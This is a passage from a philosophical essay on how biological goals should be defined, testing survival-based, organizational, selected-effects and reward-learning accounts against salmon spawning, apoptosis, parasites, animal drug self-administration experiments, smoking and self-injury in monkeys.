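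The difference is tiny in this example, but it would grow if one flood could destroy all of a fish's eggs, since the lineage could then continue only through a surviving parent. In a large population, selection generally favours the higher average. So a theory that defines goals by what helps a lineage last could disagree with one that defines them by what selection favoured. The salmon fits the second theory more securely.

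### Parent and offspring as one organization

Defenders of the organizational account wanted functions to depend on what traits do now, so they can't simply borrow Millikan's answer. Semen is the clearest example of their problem. It meets the account's production condition in the father, whose body makes it, but fails the contribution condition because it does nothing to keep him alive. In the child, it meets the contribution condition by helping bring the child into existence, but fails the production condition because the child didn't make it.

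Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, answer that the relevant organization can last longer than one animal. Even within one animal, self-maintenance takes time. A stomach digests food now and benefits later, after the animal has replaced some of its material. An egg, a newly hatched fish and an adult salmon look very different, but we treat them as stages of the same system. According to Saborido and colleagues, these stages form one system because each passes its organization on to the next through an unbroken material connection.

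Parents and offspring are also connected in this way, because part of the parent's body becomes the offspring. Saborido and colleagues conclude that the two form a single self-maintaining organization, and that whether we look at one animal or the pair is only a matter of "zooming". On this view, semen meets both conditions, because the longer-lived organization produces it and depends on it. The same reasoning applies to a salmon's eggs and, presumably, to the swim to the spawning gravel.

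They also argue that reproduction is a normal form of self-maintenance rather than an addition to it. A chemical system falls apart if it makes its components more slowly than they decay, and it grows and eventually divides if it makes them faster. It could maintain itself without reproducing only if the two rates matched exactly, which is unlikely.

Other organizational theorists had treated the species or the population as the system that reproduction maintains. Saborido and colleagues avoid this, partly because the philosopher Craig Delancey had objected that species have no clear boundaries or stable form. But their criterion also leaves boundaries unclear. A salmon's organization passes to thousands of eggs at once, so all the siblings belong to the same organization as their mother. And if we trace the material connections back far enough, the salmon and the bear that eats it share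 an ancestor. Feeding the bear would then help maintain an organization that includes the salmon, but being eaten is not one of the salmon's goals.

Saborido and colleagues can reply that how much to count as the thing that persists depends on what one is trying to explain. That is reasonable for a biologist who already knows that eggs are for reproduction. It is less helpful if we want the theory to identify the salmon's goal, because choosing the parent and its offspring, rather than the parent alone or all vertebrates, already assumes that the goal is to have offspring.

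Capraru mentions a further objection, from the philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez, that the organizational account can explain functions like these only by becoming a historical theory. The worry is understandable, because this year's swim can't have helped to cause itself. The swims of the salmon's parents helped to cause it, and Millikan bases functions on that sort of historical fact.

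### Two kinds of function

Delancey's own solution is to define two kinds of function instead of one. As Saborido and colleagues report it, a trait has a self-sustaining function if what it does helps keep that trait in existence, and a self-reproducing function if what it does helps bring about another trait of the same type, in the same system or in another system of the same type. A heart has both, since pumping blood keeps the heart alive and also keeps its owner alive to have children with hearts. The salmon's final swim has only a self-reproducing function.

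This gives the right answer for the salmon without treating it and its young as a single system. Delancey and his critics both appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more kinds of thing than necessary. Delancey thinks the split needs fewer assumptions about what counts as a system, while Saborido and colleagues think it adds an unnecessary kind of function.

The split creates a larger problem for a theory of goals. If producing another system of the same type can be a goal in its own right, then not every goal has to serve the persistence of the system that has it, and we have to give up the first of the three claims the problem began with. Giving it up may be right, but organisms then have at least two basic goals, and we need a reason not to add more.

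Saborido and colleagues raise another difficulty for theories that define a trait's function by how the trait reproduces itself. A cancer reproduces itself very well, so such a theory might have to attribute functions to the cancer's traits. Their target is earlier theories, but the objection seems to apply to Delancey's self-reproducing functions too, unless Delancey also requires that the larger system benefit.

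### Cells that destroy themselves

Saborido and colleagues' theory has more trouble with cells that kill themselves. Holt discusses apoptosis, an orderly form of cell death by which an adult human loses roughly ten billion cells a day. An enzyme called caspase-3 cuts a protein that holds back a second enzyme, which then breaks up the cell's DNA. Other cells digest the remains. Apoptosis removes the tissue between an embryo's fingers, as well as cells with damaged DNA that might otherwise form tumours.

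Biologists readily say that caspase-3 has a function, but it doesn't help maintain the cell it is in. It does help maintain the body, but the body's survival can't preserve that particular molecule, which has helped destroy itself along with the cell. Considering the lineage instead of the body doesn't change this. Holt therefore recommends Delancey's split. By preventing a tumour, one molecule of caspase-3 helps keep alive a body that will make more molecules of the same type.

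Holt also finds a problem of "blurry boundaries" in the unified account. If caspase-3 works for the body rather than the cell, it's not obvious why the rest of the cell doesn't too. If a salmon's eggs work for the lineage, perhaps its heart and gills do too. The individual salmon's survival would then be only a means to the lineage's survival, although the organizational account started from the individual.

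Some single-celled algae are an even harder case, because the death of the cell is the death of the organism. Their programmed cell death (apoptosis) can help nearby cells of the same species reproduce, and it harms those of a different strain. Biologists have suggested that selection favoured it because the cells it helps are often relatives. The dying cell leaves fewer offspring, so its own line of descent gains nothing. The selected-effects account can still explain the behaviour, because relatives that inherit the same tendency leave more offspring, but a theory that counts only parents and their young as the persisting system can't explain it.

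### Parasites and whose lineage it is

Capraru gives the example of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which alters the brain and behaviour of mice in a way that helps it spread. Infected mice can lose their fear of cats, and the parasite reproduces sexually inside cats. The change doesn't help the mouse or the combination of mouse and parasite survive, since a cat that eats the mouse destroys both. Capraru concludes that the organizational account gives the change no function unless the account is specially modified, although the change's function is plainly to spread the parasite.

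Treating the parasite's lineage as the system that persists does not give the mouse's altered behaviour a function under the organizational account. The lineage benefits from the behaviour and goes on to cause the same change in other mice, but the account assigns functions only to parts of the system that they maintain, and the behaviour belongs to a mouse. The selected-effects account does not have this restriction.

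That makes the selected-effects account better at identifying functions, but we still can't tell from a function alone whose goal something is. When an infected mouse walks up to a cat, its behaviour may have the function of getting the parasite into the cat, but the mouse is surely not trying to get eaten. This difference between function and goal is easy to miss with salmon, because the lineage that benefits is their own. A defender of the lineage repair could require that an animal's goals benefit its own lineage, which would exclude the mouse. The altruistic algae would then be a problem again, unless the defender also counted relatives.

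### Keeping survival as the only goal

Someone who finds all this too complicated could keep the original definition and deny that spawning is one of the salmon's goals. A serious argument for this strict view starts from Binswanger's point in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* that a living thing must act to remain in existence. A rock stays in existence without doing anything, but a salmon that stops moving water over its gills will soon die. Binswanger defines an organism's needs as the conditions it must satisfy by its own action to remain in existence. By that definition a young salmon needs food, but no salmon needs to spawn. Binswanger still counts reproduction among the vital processes in which organisms move themselves.

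In *A Defense of Egoism*, Ho (2017) argues that a living thing's only ultimate end is survival, not reproduction. Ho imagines a universe that contains only one living thing. Its end is to survive, and it would not gain a new end if an asteroid or a second organism later appeared. If facts outside an organism can't affect its ultimate end, then the existence of a lineage can't either.

Ho argues that being well equipped to do something doesn't make it an end, so the fact that salmon have bodies built for spawning doesn't show that spawning is an end for them. An organism might happen to fit perfectly into some enormous natural machine, but a lifeless part could fit just as well, so serving the machine has nothing to do with being alive. Ho adds that reproduction could have followed any pattern. Organisms might have emerged fully formed from a pool of slime, without parents. Ho finds it implausible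 that what an organism ought to do depends on such accidents.

The strict view leaves no doubt about whose goal survival is, and it avoids having to decide how many relatives to include. But Ho's argument from bodily equipment also removes one reason for choosing survival. If having a body built for spawning doesn't make spawning an end, having one built for survival doesn't make survival an end either. Ho accepts this and rests the case on what it is to be alive. Someone who agrees with Corti that no norm follows from what an organism needs to exist will want a further argument for why being alive makes survival an end.

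Ho is also asking what is good for an organism, not what it is trying to do. One could agree that spawning does a salmon no good and still say the salmon is trying to spawn. As a definition of goals, though, the strict view has the same problem with the salmon as with the hunger striker. It counts success as an error, so it can't explain why a salmon that swims into a dead-end stream might turn round and try another.

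### A salmon without ancestors

From the moment it appeared, Ho's solitary organism would have the goal of surviving. On Millikan's account, it would have no functions, because it has no history. Millikan accepts this consequence and illustrates it with an exact double of the reader that forms when scattered molecules come together by accident. The double's heart doesn't have the function of circulating blood, and scratching an itch has no function for the double either.

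Millikan defends this by comparing the definition of function to the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists didn't reach that definition by asking what people would call water in imaginary cases. Litmus paper turning red is a good sign of acidity, but it isn't what acidity is. Likewise, a complex, well-organized body is only a sign of functions, though a completely reliable one in the actual world, where nothing remotely as complex as a person has ever formed by accident.

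This is a fairly good defence of a theory of functions, but it works less well for goals. Suppose an exact double of a salmon formed in the river. It would swim upstream and leap repeatedly at the waterfall, just like the salmon beside it. We could predict either fish's movements equally well by assuming that it was trying to get upstream. We could deny the double a goal because of its history only if we stopped using the word "goal" for the thing that makes these predictions work.

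The organizational account handles the double better, because the double's heart would keep it alive from the start and its eggs could begin a new lineage. It does worse with an ordinary salmon whose eggs all die. That fish never becomes part of a longer-lived organization with surviving young, so its swim seems to fail the contribution condition, even if it behaved exactly like neighbours whose eggs survived. Millikan's account can handle this fish, because its ancestors' eggs did survive.

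### People who don't want descendants

Defining goals by the survival of the lineage rather than the individual accounts for salmon but has trouble with contraception. People who use contraception are clearly pursuing a goal, since they plan ahead and switch methods if the first one doesn't suit them. For someone who never wants children, achieving that goal means having no descendants. Contraception can help a lineage when parents use it to space out births and look after each child better, but that doesn't apply to someone who wants no children.

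A defender could allow a goal to serve either the individual or the lineage. Fight Aging!'s *Female Sterilization and Male Castration Increase Lifespan Across Vertebrate Species* describes research on zoo records and human data that found females lived longer after any form of contraception. On the combined definition, a woman's use of contraception could have a goal, but that goal would be a longer life, which is probably not why she uses it. In males, only lower hormone levels lengthened life. A vasectomy stops sperm without lowering a man's hormones, so it would neither lengthen his life nor help his lineage, and the combined definition would give it no goal.

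Smoking also fails both tests. It shortens smokers' lives, and their ancestors, most of whom had never seen tobacco, didn't leave more children by smoking. Millikan's second condition may solve this problem, because it lets a desire get its function from the mechanism that produced it, even if nobody's ancestors had that desire. Learning might also select behaviour within a single lifetime, as natural selection does over many generations. In either case, an explanation of why someone wants a cigarette would have to begin with the smoker's own brain and history, and it would probably no longer involve the survival of anything.

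## Smoking: goals set by reward and learning

A long-term smoker may have lit a hundred thousand cigarettes, which gives learning many chances to shape a goal. Those cigarettes also take years off the smoker's life. Jackson, Jarvis and West (2025), in *The price of a cigarette*, estimate from British data that each cigarette shortens life by about 20 minutes on average, 17 for men and 22 for women. The UK government's *Quit for a week and save a day, say health experts* (2024) estimates that someone who smokes ten a day loses about 50 days of life a year. At the same rate, someone who smoked twenty a day for forty years would lose about eleven years.

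Individual smokers differ widely from this average. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, smoking eventually kills at least half of the people who keep doing it, and the rest lose no years of life. Those who die of it in middle age lose about 20 to 25 years. Much of the loss is avoidable. In *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality*, Cho, Brill and colleagues (2024) found that people who had stopped for ten years or more survived about as long as people who had never smoked. *Smoking Cessation, or How to Avert Half a Billion Premature Deaths* (2024) estimates that tobacco will kill 50 to 70 per cent of the roughly 1.1 billion people who smoke.

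*Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, reports that 67.7 per cent of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent tried to that year, but only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded. In the UK, 4.9 million adults smoked in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*. A poll reported in Drink and Drugs News' *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026) found that more than half of smokers there would like to stop.

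### Animals that took drugs until they died

People start smoking for many reasons, including friends and advertising. Experiments on animals remove most of these influences. Deneau, Yanagita and Seevers (1969), in *Self-Administration of Psychoactive Substances by the Monkey*, gave rhesus monkeys access to drugs at any hour. Each monkey lived in a small cubicle with food and water, and wore a harness attached to the wall by a jointed arm, which carried a tube into a vein. Pressing one lever injected the drug, while pressing another produced the same sounds but sent the drug back to its bottle, so the experimenters could check whether a monkey was pressing for the drug.

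Some monkeys began without help, and others began only after a machine had given them regular doses. What happened to them depended heavily on the drug:

| Drug | What happened to monkeys that took it |
|---|---|
| Morphine | Stayed in good health unless they caught an infection; the longest trial lasted 16 months |
| Codeine | All five died within 6 to 8 weeks |
| Cocaine | Convulsions, then death within 30 days |
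| Cocaine and morphine | All four died within 2 to 4 weeks |
| Pentobarbital, a sedative | Gained weight and stayed in good condition |
| Alcohol | Lost a lot of weight; two suffocated while unconscious |
| Caffeine | No visible harm |

None of the monkeys kept up lever-pressing for salt water, and none started taking mescaline, even after a month of automatic doses.

These results are awkward for a survival-based account of goals. Monkeys that pressed a lever for pentobarbital gained weight, while those that pressed for codeine died. If a goal has to help the animal survive, the codeine monkeys had no goal in pressing. Yet they pressed in much the same way as the pentobarbital monkeys and increased their doses over a similar number of weeks. It is hard to see why a drug's effect on lifespan should decide whether a monkey was trying to get the drug.

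The evidence for a goal is weaker towards the end of the cocaine trials. Monkeys that had taken a lot of cocaine pressed the useless lever as often as the one that worked, and ignored raisins and sweets. By then they may not have been trying to get anything. After two to five days they stopped, exhausted, and slept fitfully and ate often for between 12 hours and five days before starting again.

Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, describes a similar experiment by Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise, in which 90 per cent of rats with unlimited cocaine died within a month. Cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst, so the rats may not have badly wanted the food they gave up. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a 1985 newspaper report, describes rats that took heroin as well groomed and close to their starting weight, whereas rats on cocaine lost up to 47 per cent of their weight. Bozarth and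 Wise suggested that the purity of the cocaine could explain some of the deaths.

Critics of such experiments suspect that the animals took drugs because they were alone in a bare cage. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989), in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, compared rats housed in groups with rats housed alone. They studied how rats learn to press a lever for a drug, not whether a rat with company would keep pressing until it died. If the critics are right, the experiments exaggerate the power of drugs over animals in better surroundings. But a goal that arises only in a bare cage is still the animal's goal, and people smoke in much better surroundings.

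### How learning can produce a harmful goal

Natural selection takes generations to change behaviour, but an animal may need to change within a day. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, concludes that goals must rest on reward, roughly a brain process that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the hunger, and the person worked out that opening the fridge would help satisfy it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern as two nested processes. The outer process, such as death or reproduction, is slow but tracks what really matters. It shapes an inner process that learns quickly but can learn the wrong thing.

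A simple learning rule is enough to show how this goes wrong for smokers. Let V be the value that the smoker's brain has assigned to smoking so far, and let r be the reward from the latest cigarette. After each cigarette, the value changes to

V + 0.2(r − V)

Each cigarette moves the value V a fifth of the way towards the latest reward. If V starts at 0 and every cigarette gives a reward of 1, the first five cigarettes bring it to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. After n cigarettes V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so it reaches 0.89 after ten and keeps approaching 1.

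If each cigarette also caused an immediate pain worth −3, r would be 1 − 3 = −2, and after five cigarettes V would be −1.34. The smoker would soon stop. But if the same harm comes thirty years later, r is still 1 at every step and V still reaches 0.67, even if the harm is a thousand times worse. By the time a person who smokes ten a day falls ill, V will have changed about 110,000 times without the illness affecting it.

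This is a model of only one process in the brain. People can also learn about cancer from a doctor, and more elaborate learning rules can connect an outcome with something that happened much earlier. But the simple rule explains how someone can know about the harm and still find cigarettes as attractive as ever.

A learned goal can outlast its benefit in two ways. In the first, the reward stops but the learned value takes time to fall. If cigarettes suddenly gave no reward, V would drop from 0.67 to 0.54 after one more cigarette and to 0.22 after five. In the second, the benefit ends but the reward continues, so the rule doesn't lower the value. Sweet food was scarce for most of human history, and it still tastes good to people who already eat too much of it. Smoking is a more extreme case, because nicotine produces reward but has never provided nourishment.

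Natural selection could eventually correct the reward process itself. Ainslie suggests this may be happening with alcohol, since some populations carry a gene that makes it less attractive. In the meantime, reward can lead people to act against reproduction, as it does when they use contraception.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a more general version of this argument. In a passage that LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes, they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection leaves an animal with mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, but it can't adjust the animal's behaviour to suit its own situation. The wiki's example is that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, as they would if taste adjusted to maximize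 fitness.

We could say of anyone, even a person who takes a vow of celibacy, that they aim at fitness but have out-of-date expectations about what promotes it. Saying this of a smoker wouldn't help us guess whether she will buy cigarettes or nicotine gum.

Tooby and Cosmides explain how bad goals can exist, but not which behaviours have goals. A person who blinks when a fly comes near is also executing an adaptation. We still need to explain what makes nicotine the goal of smoking.

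### Functions that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that learning can give functions to brain states, much as natural selection gives functions to organs. Suppose a smoker's brain enters a particular state whenever the smoker sees a tobacconist's shop. The brain learns to connect that state with going in, because the state is a reliable sign of a tobacconist's and going in has led to nicotine before. For Dretske, the state then has the function of indicating tobacconists, and the smoker wants the outcome that reinforced going in, which is nicotine.

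On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, producing an outcome is a system's task if the system produces it robustly, across a range of circumstances, and if some process has stabilized the behaviour because of that outcome. Getting nicotine meets both conditions, because smokers are flexible about where they get cigarettes and past rewards have stabilized the habit of buying them. The stabilizing process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own persistence. Since any of these can suffice, smoking can have a goal even though it fails the survival test.

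Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory extends the selected-effects account to things that don't reproduce. A trait can get its function from an effect that helped it persist in a population while its rivals disappeared. Connections between nerve cells don't reproduce, but experience strengthens some and eliminates others. A person's ways of relaxing after work may compete in the same way. If smoking replaced an evening walk because nicotine worked faster, then the function of the smoking is to supply nicotine.

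Garson requires a population because otherwise lasting a long time would be enough to create functions. A hard rock lasts longer on a beach than a soft one, but its hardness isn't for anything. This requirement makes smoking a less clear case. If a man takes up cigarettes and still takes his walks, neither habit has replaced the other, so it isn't obvious that any selection took place, even though he wants to smoke as much as any other smoker does.

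All these theories can separate the goal of smoking from its side effects without reference to survival. Nicotine, unlike lung damage, made the smoker more likely to light another cigarette. As a defender of survival could point out, natural selection probably preserved the learning system because it usually helped animals stay alive. This explains why animals can acquire goals at all, but it doesn't explain why a dog reaching under the sofa is trying to get a ball while a smoker walking to the shop is trying to get nicotine. Both behaviours come from the same learning system, and the benefits of having that system are the same in both cases.

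Learning histories don't always give the right goal either. A gambler who once blew on the dice and won may blow on them for years. The blowing has never caused a win, so learning can't have preserved the habit because it causes wins, but the gambler is still trying to win. A teenager smoking a first cigarette has never been rewarded by nicotine. A learning theorist can say that the teenager wants the approval of friends, which has been rewarding before, and this seems right. Past rewards that would explain a prisoner's first hunger strike are harder to find.

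The theory is also easy to make true by definition. Ainslie thinks that reward can come from a person's own imagination, so a good story can become a goal. Someone who believes that Matisse painted the picture on their wall may enjoy the belief whether or not it is true. If so, a theorist could always claim that an unseen inner reward motivates the hunger strike. To say that people pursue what rewards them, we need a way to detect reward other than by looking at what they pursue. Brain recordings might provide one.

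### Markers

Hill and colleagues offer a different way to connect a harmful behaviour with a benefit. They point out that organisms mostly respond to signs of what they need rather than to the thing itself. They call such a sign a marker. In their definition, x is a marker for y, relative to an organism, a goal and an environment, when four conditions hold:

1. The organism directs its behaviour towards y in pursuit of the goal.
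2. x and y are different things.
3. x is either a feature of y or something separate that regularly goes with y.
4. The organism could use x to achieve the goal.

Blood clotting works this way. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the blood normally touches only when a vessel tears. The system is fast because a platelet needs to detect only one simple thing, however complicated the wound. But the sequence can also appear on a fatty deposit in an artery, so a clot can form where none is needed. Hill and colleagues call this a mistake of misidentification.

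Meals also end because of markers. The goal of eating is to get nutrients to the body's tissues, but this can take hours, and an animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much. Instead, the stretching of the stomach and several hormones end the meal. Delay makes the marker necessary, and it also keeps lung disease out of r. A benefit or harm that comes hours or years later can't guide behaviour at the time unless something present stands in for it.

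Animals can learn new markers. Any sound that regularly comes before food can direct an animal to food as well as a smell can. Hill and colleagues connect this learning with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When monkeys touched fruit or tasted juice, the cells that release dopamine became more active.

This account could perhaps be extended to smoking. Nicotine also increases dopamine activity, so the smoker's brain may respond as though it had found food, much as platelets respond to a fatty deposit as though it were a wound. Smoking would then be a mistaken pursuit of nourishment. This would fit a survival-based account, because nourishment helps the smoker survive, and the harm would come from error rather than from achieving the goal.

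Pursuing a proxy is different from being mistaken about a marker. An animal that follows a false smell of food is looking for food, so it should lose interest when it finds none. If the smell were a proxy it was pursuing, the animal would want the smell itself and would carry on, as smokers do with smoking.

### Nicotine, relief or nourishment?

One way to find out what someone wants is to give them part of it and see whether they stop seeking it. Pickard describes the standard method psychologists use to do this with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating that food. The rat is then returned to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it had been pressing to get the food, it should now press less than other rats do.

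This test counts heavily against nourishment as the goal of smoking. A large meal would satisfy someone who was looking for food, but many smokers light up as soon as they finish one. Nourishment may help explain why the brain has a reward system for nicotine to act on, even though it isn't the smoker's goal.

Relief from withdrawal is a better candidate for the goal of smoking, but it may not explain why people start. Deneau and colleagues chose monkeys that had never taken the drug being tested, so that they could distinguish between relief and the drug's other effects. These monkeys had no withdrawal symptoms at first, so something about the drug itself must have attracted them. Relief probably became a second motive later. When a blocked tube or a mechanical fault cut off the morphine, monkeys became severely ill and pressed the lever almost continuously. Cocaine and amphetamine, which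 according to Deneau and colleagues don't cause physical dependence, attracted monkeys without this second motive. The researchers didn't test nicotine, but smoking could easily follow the same course, with the goal changing while the behaviour stays the same.

The learning rule can't distinguish smoking for pleasure from smoking for relief. Suppose a cigarette raises a contented smoker's mood from 0 to 1 and that of a smoker in withdrawal from −1 to 0. In both cases r is 1, and V reaches 0.67 after five cigarettes. To tell the two smokers apart, we could give them something that prevents withdrawal but isn't enjoyable. Only the smoker who wanted relief should then lose interest in cigarettes.

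Other ways of taking nicotine provide some evidence that people want the drug rather than the smoke. In 2025 Great Britain had about 5.4 million e-cigarette users and 4.8 million smokers, according to the Office for National Statistics. E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, but they also preserve the familiar movements and the break from work, so their popularity doesn't show that nicotine is all people want from a cigarette. A nicotine patch is a better test because it supplies only the drug. Someone who wears a patch and still longs to go outside with a cigarette must want something besides nicotine.

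Pickard also discusses the possibility that some drug-taking has no goal. In experiments, rats that have only recently learned to press a lever for food do so less once the food has lost its appeal. Rats with long training keep pressing as much as before, even when the food has lost its appeal. Psychologists call this persistent pressing habitual and attribute it to a cue, such as a light, that triggers it directly.

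The rule for updating V produces exactly this pattern. It stores a number for smoking and no information about what smoking leads to. If nicotine lost its appeal overnight, V would still be 0.67 in the morning, and it would fall only as the smoker tried more cigarettes. A smoker who pursues nicotine as a goal would work out the value afresh each time, perhaps like this:

value of lighting up = chance that it supplies nicotine × present desire for nicotine

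If the chance is 0.9 and the desire is 1, the value is 0.9. If a patch reduces the desire to 0.1, the value drops to 0.09 before the smoker smokes another cigarette. So learning from reward can make a behaviour likely without giving it a goal, and we need to know which kind of learning is involved before we can say that reward has set a goal.

If a man lights a cigarette without thinking whenever his coffee arrives, a defender of the survival-based account may be able to deny that he has a goal. That is harder to deny when the same man crosses town at midnight to find an open shop. Pickard notes that researchers call behaviour habitual merely because they have found no evidence that it is goal-directed, so an insensitive test could make goal-directed behaviour look like a habit. Even well-trained rats eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing.

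### The puzzle of addiction

Pickard's "puzzle of addiction" is why people keep taking drugs when the harms outweigh the benefits by so much that it doesn't seem worth it. This is close to the problem of bad goals, but it concerns what is worth doing by the person's own standards, or at least by standards that include more than staying alive. A patient with a week to live who enjoys a last cigarette may be shortening that week slightly, which isn't puzzling. Someone who loses a job and a marriage over a drug that has no effect on lifespan is a full example of the puzzle, even though the goal isn't bad for survival.

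The traditional solution is that craving is irresistible. Pickard cites Benjamin Rush, an American physician who wrote in 1812 of drinkers who said they would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. If smokers' cravings were literally irresistible, we might doubt that they were pursuing a goal at all, just as we wouldn't say that a person falling downstairs has the goal of reaching the bottom.

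Pickard argues that cravings are not irresistible. One argument she considers, from the philosopher Gary Watson, is that you can push a boulder as hard as you can and find that you can't move it, but you can't resist your own desire as hard as you can, because part of you wants to act on it. Pickard doesn't think this settles the matter, since a rat can have a strong desire without being able to try to resist it. She says a rat's desire would be irresistible only if the rat went on taking the drug whatever happened, and did so because of the desire. The rats that took cocaine until they died seem to meet the first condition, but if their lever-pressing had become habitual, they didn't meet the second.

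Pickard distinguishes cravings that a cue sets off, cravings that focus on a goal, and cravings that come from an attachment to the drug. This fits the mixed results on what smokers want. It also means that smoking may have no single goal, because one cigarette is for calming down before an interview and another is for company.

The learning rule partly solves the puzzle, since it explains how an activity can stay attractive when it does enormous harm overall. It doesn't explain what a smoker is trying to do when they know about the harm and want to stop. Such a person seems to have two conflicting goals, which raises the question of whether both count as goals.

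### Hijackers and temporary preferences

People often say that drugs "hijack" the brain's reward system. Ainslie applies the term only to rewards that a person prefers temporarily. Addictive drugs and ordinary pleasures act through the same process, so we can't identify a hijacker by how the reward works. If a person's preference for smoking were stable, smoking would be like any other goal, except that it might eventually reduce the number of their descendants. Ainslie considers a goal real if it survives temporary preferences.

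One explanation of temporary preferences is that people discount the future hyperbolically. In the usual formula, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that a cigarette is worth 5 to a smoker who has just given up, and that easier breathing, which the UK government promises after 72 hours, is worth 10. Let k be 1. A week before the moment of temptation, the cigarette is worth 5/8 = 0.63 and the easier breathing, which is ten days away, is worth 10/11 = 0.91. The smoker intends to hold out. When the moment comes, the cigarette is worth 5 and the easier breathing only 10/4 = 2.5. The preference reverses two days beforehand and will reverse again once the temptation has passed.

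This wouldn't happen if each day of delay reduced value by the same percentage. Both rewards would then grow in value at the same rate as they came closer, so the more valuable one would stay more valuable. Ainslie also mentions a second explanation, in which a drug or a strong emotion briefly makes a reward more powerful, and people fail to allow for this in advance.

Ainslie's proposal distinguishes between smokers whom a survival-based definition would treat alike because they smoke the same number of cigarettes and lose the same number of years. For many of the two-thirds of American smokers who want to quit, the cigarette hijacks their behavior and quitting is the goal. For a contented smoker who has weighed the risks and never wants to stop, smoking is an ordinary goal. This distinction seems fair, and it explains why we might help someone who wants to quit resist a cigarette but would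 only argue with the contented smoker.

As a definition of what behaviour aims at, though, Ainslie's test leaves out goals that people later regret. A woman who gave up smoking on Monday may go looking for cigarettes on Thursday night and regret it by Friday. On Thursday she is still trying to find cigarettes, and she will ask a stranger for one if the shops are shut. We can't predict that by saying that her goal is to give up. The test is better at identifying the goals a person would stand by, which are only some of the goals their behaviour has.

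It may also be unclear which preference is temporary. The UK government reported that 53 per cent of smokers planned to quit as a New Year's resolution for 2025, and some had surely abandoned the resolution by February. In Mother Jones' *Monster of 2025* (2025), the writer, who smokes, feels like an idiot at "every seventh cigarette", and so presumably not at the other six. If the wish to stop comes and goes while the smoking continues, Ainslie's test could classify smoking as the stable goal and the wish to stop as the temporary preference.

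Animals are harder still, because they can't say they want to stop. The monkeys with access to alcohol sometimes stopped drinking it for two to four days, despite severe withdrawal symptoms, and then started again. Their preference might have reversed, or they might just have been too ill to drink. An experimenter could find out by adding a lever that disconnected the supply for the following week. If a monkey regularly pressed the lever while it was abstaining, it would be protecting itself from a later preference, and Ainslie could reasonably call the alcohol a hijacker.

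## Self-injury under stress: malfunction or a way of coping

The monkeys that kept pressing a lever for alcohol got alcohol, but it is harder to see what a monkey gets from biting its own arm. Self-injury is therefore the best case for someone who defines goals by survival and wants to deny that a regular behaviour has a goal. The biting might be a malfunction, like a cramp. Or the monkey might bite itself to calm down, in which case it has a goal and injures itself in reaching it.

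### Which animals injure themselves

*Self-injurious behavior in rhesus monkeys* (2003) reports that 14 per cent of the individually housed monkeys in one colony had a veterinary record of wounding themselves. Biting is more common than wounding. Horton (2026), in *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory*, cites a survey of 362 macaques in which 25 per cent bit themselves but only 11 per cent had a wound a vet could detect. Novak and Meyer (2021), in *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury*, report that self-biting monkeys at their facility bit themselves daily but averaged only about two major wounds in five years.

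A typical bite therefore barely affects a monkey's chance of survival. If self-biting is a bad goal, it is because it occasionally causes a deep wound. It can also lead people to kill the animal. In Horton's case, vets put down a five-year-old macaque 11 days after it started biting itself, although the post-mortem found only scabs, faint bruises and one small patch of bleeding under the skin.

Early separation from the mother is the largest known risk factor for self-injury in monkeys. In one study that Novak and Meyer cite, nursery-reared monkeys outnumbered mother-reared ones 14 to 1 among those that injured themselves, although most nursery-reared monkeys never did so. Monkeys that came to injure themselves had also left their social group earlier, at 14 months on average, compared with 36 months for those that stayed healthy. The risk also rose with time housed alone and with the number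 of veterinary procedures. Primate centres have used such findings to change how they keep monkeys, and Novak and Meyer estimate that 1 to 5 per cent of monkeys today ever wound themselves.

Some captive parrots pluck out their own feathers, sometimes until patches of skin are bare. A plucked bird loses heat faster and may be unable to fly. Plucking resembles preening, so it could be preening that continues after it has stopped being useful, but it might also help a bored or frightened parrot cope.

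The main evidence that monkeys benefit from biting themselves is their heart rate. In ten self-injuring monkeys, it was high just before a bout of biting and returned to its usual level shortly afterwards. Novak and Meyer call this limited support for the idea that biting reduces arousal. A rival hypothesis is that biting provides stimulation in a bare cage. Some monkeys did bite themselves less once they had a companion, but puzzle feeders, play cages and objects to handle made no difference.

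People who injure themselves most often say they do it to relieve tension or distress. Memories of motives can be unreliable, so some researchers ask people to record their feelings close to the time. Novak and Meyer cite a review of 35 such studies, which supported the idea that self-injury reduces an unpleasant inner state, but not that it serves to seek stimulation, get attention or avoid other people. The relief is temporary, and the original problem comes back and leads to more self-injury. Some people who injure themselves later attempt suicide. The treatment with the best evidence for adolescents is a form of dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches other ways of handling distress and has a moderate effect.

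### A part that escapes regulation

Someone who defines goals by survival can call a monkey's self-biting a malfunction, like an irregular heartbeat. The animal has a goal, but its heart is failing to do what the animal needs, and nobody would say the heart is trying to beat irregularly. On this view, the only question about self-biting is which part of the monkey has gone wrong.

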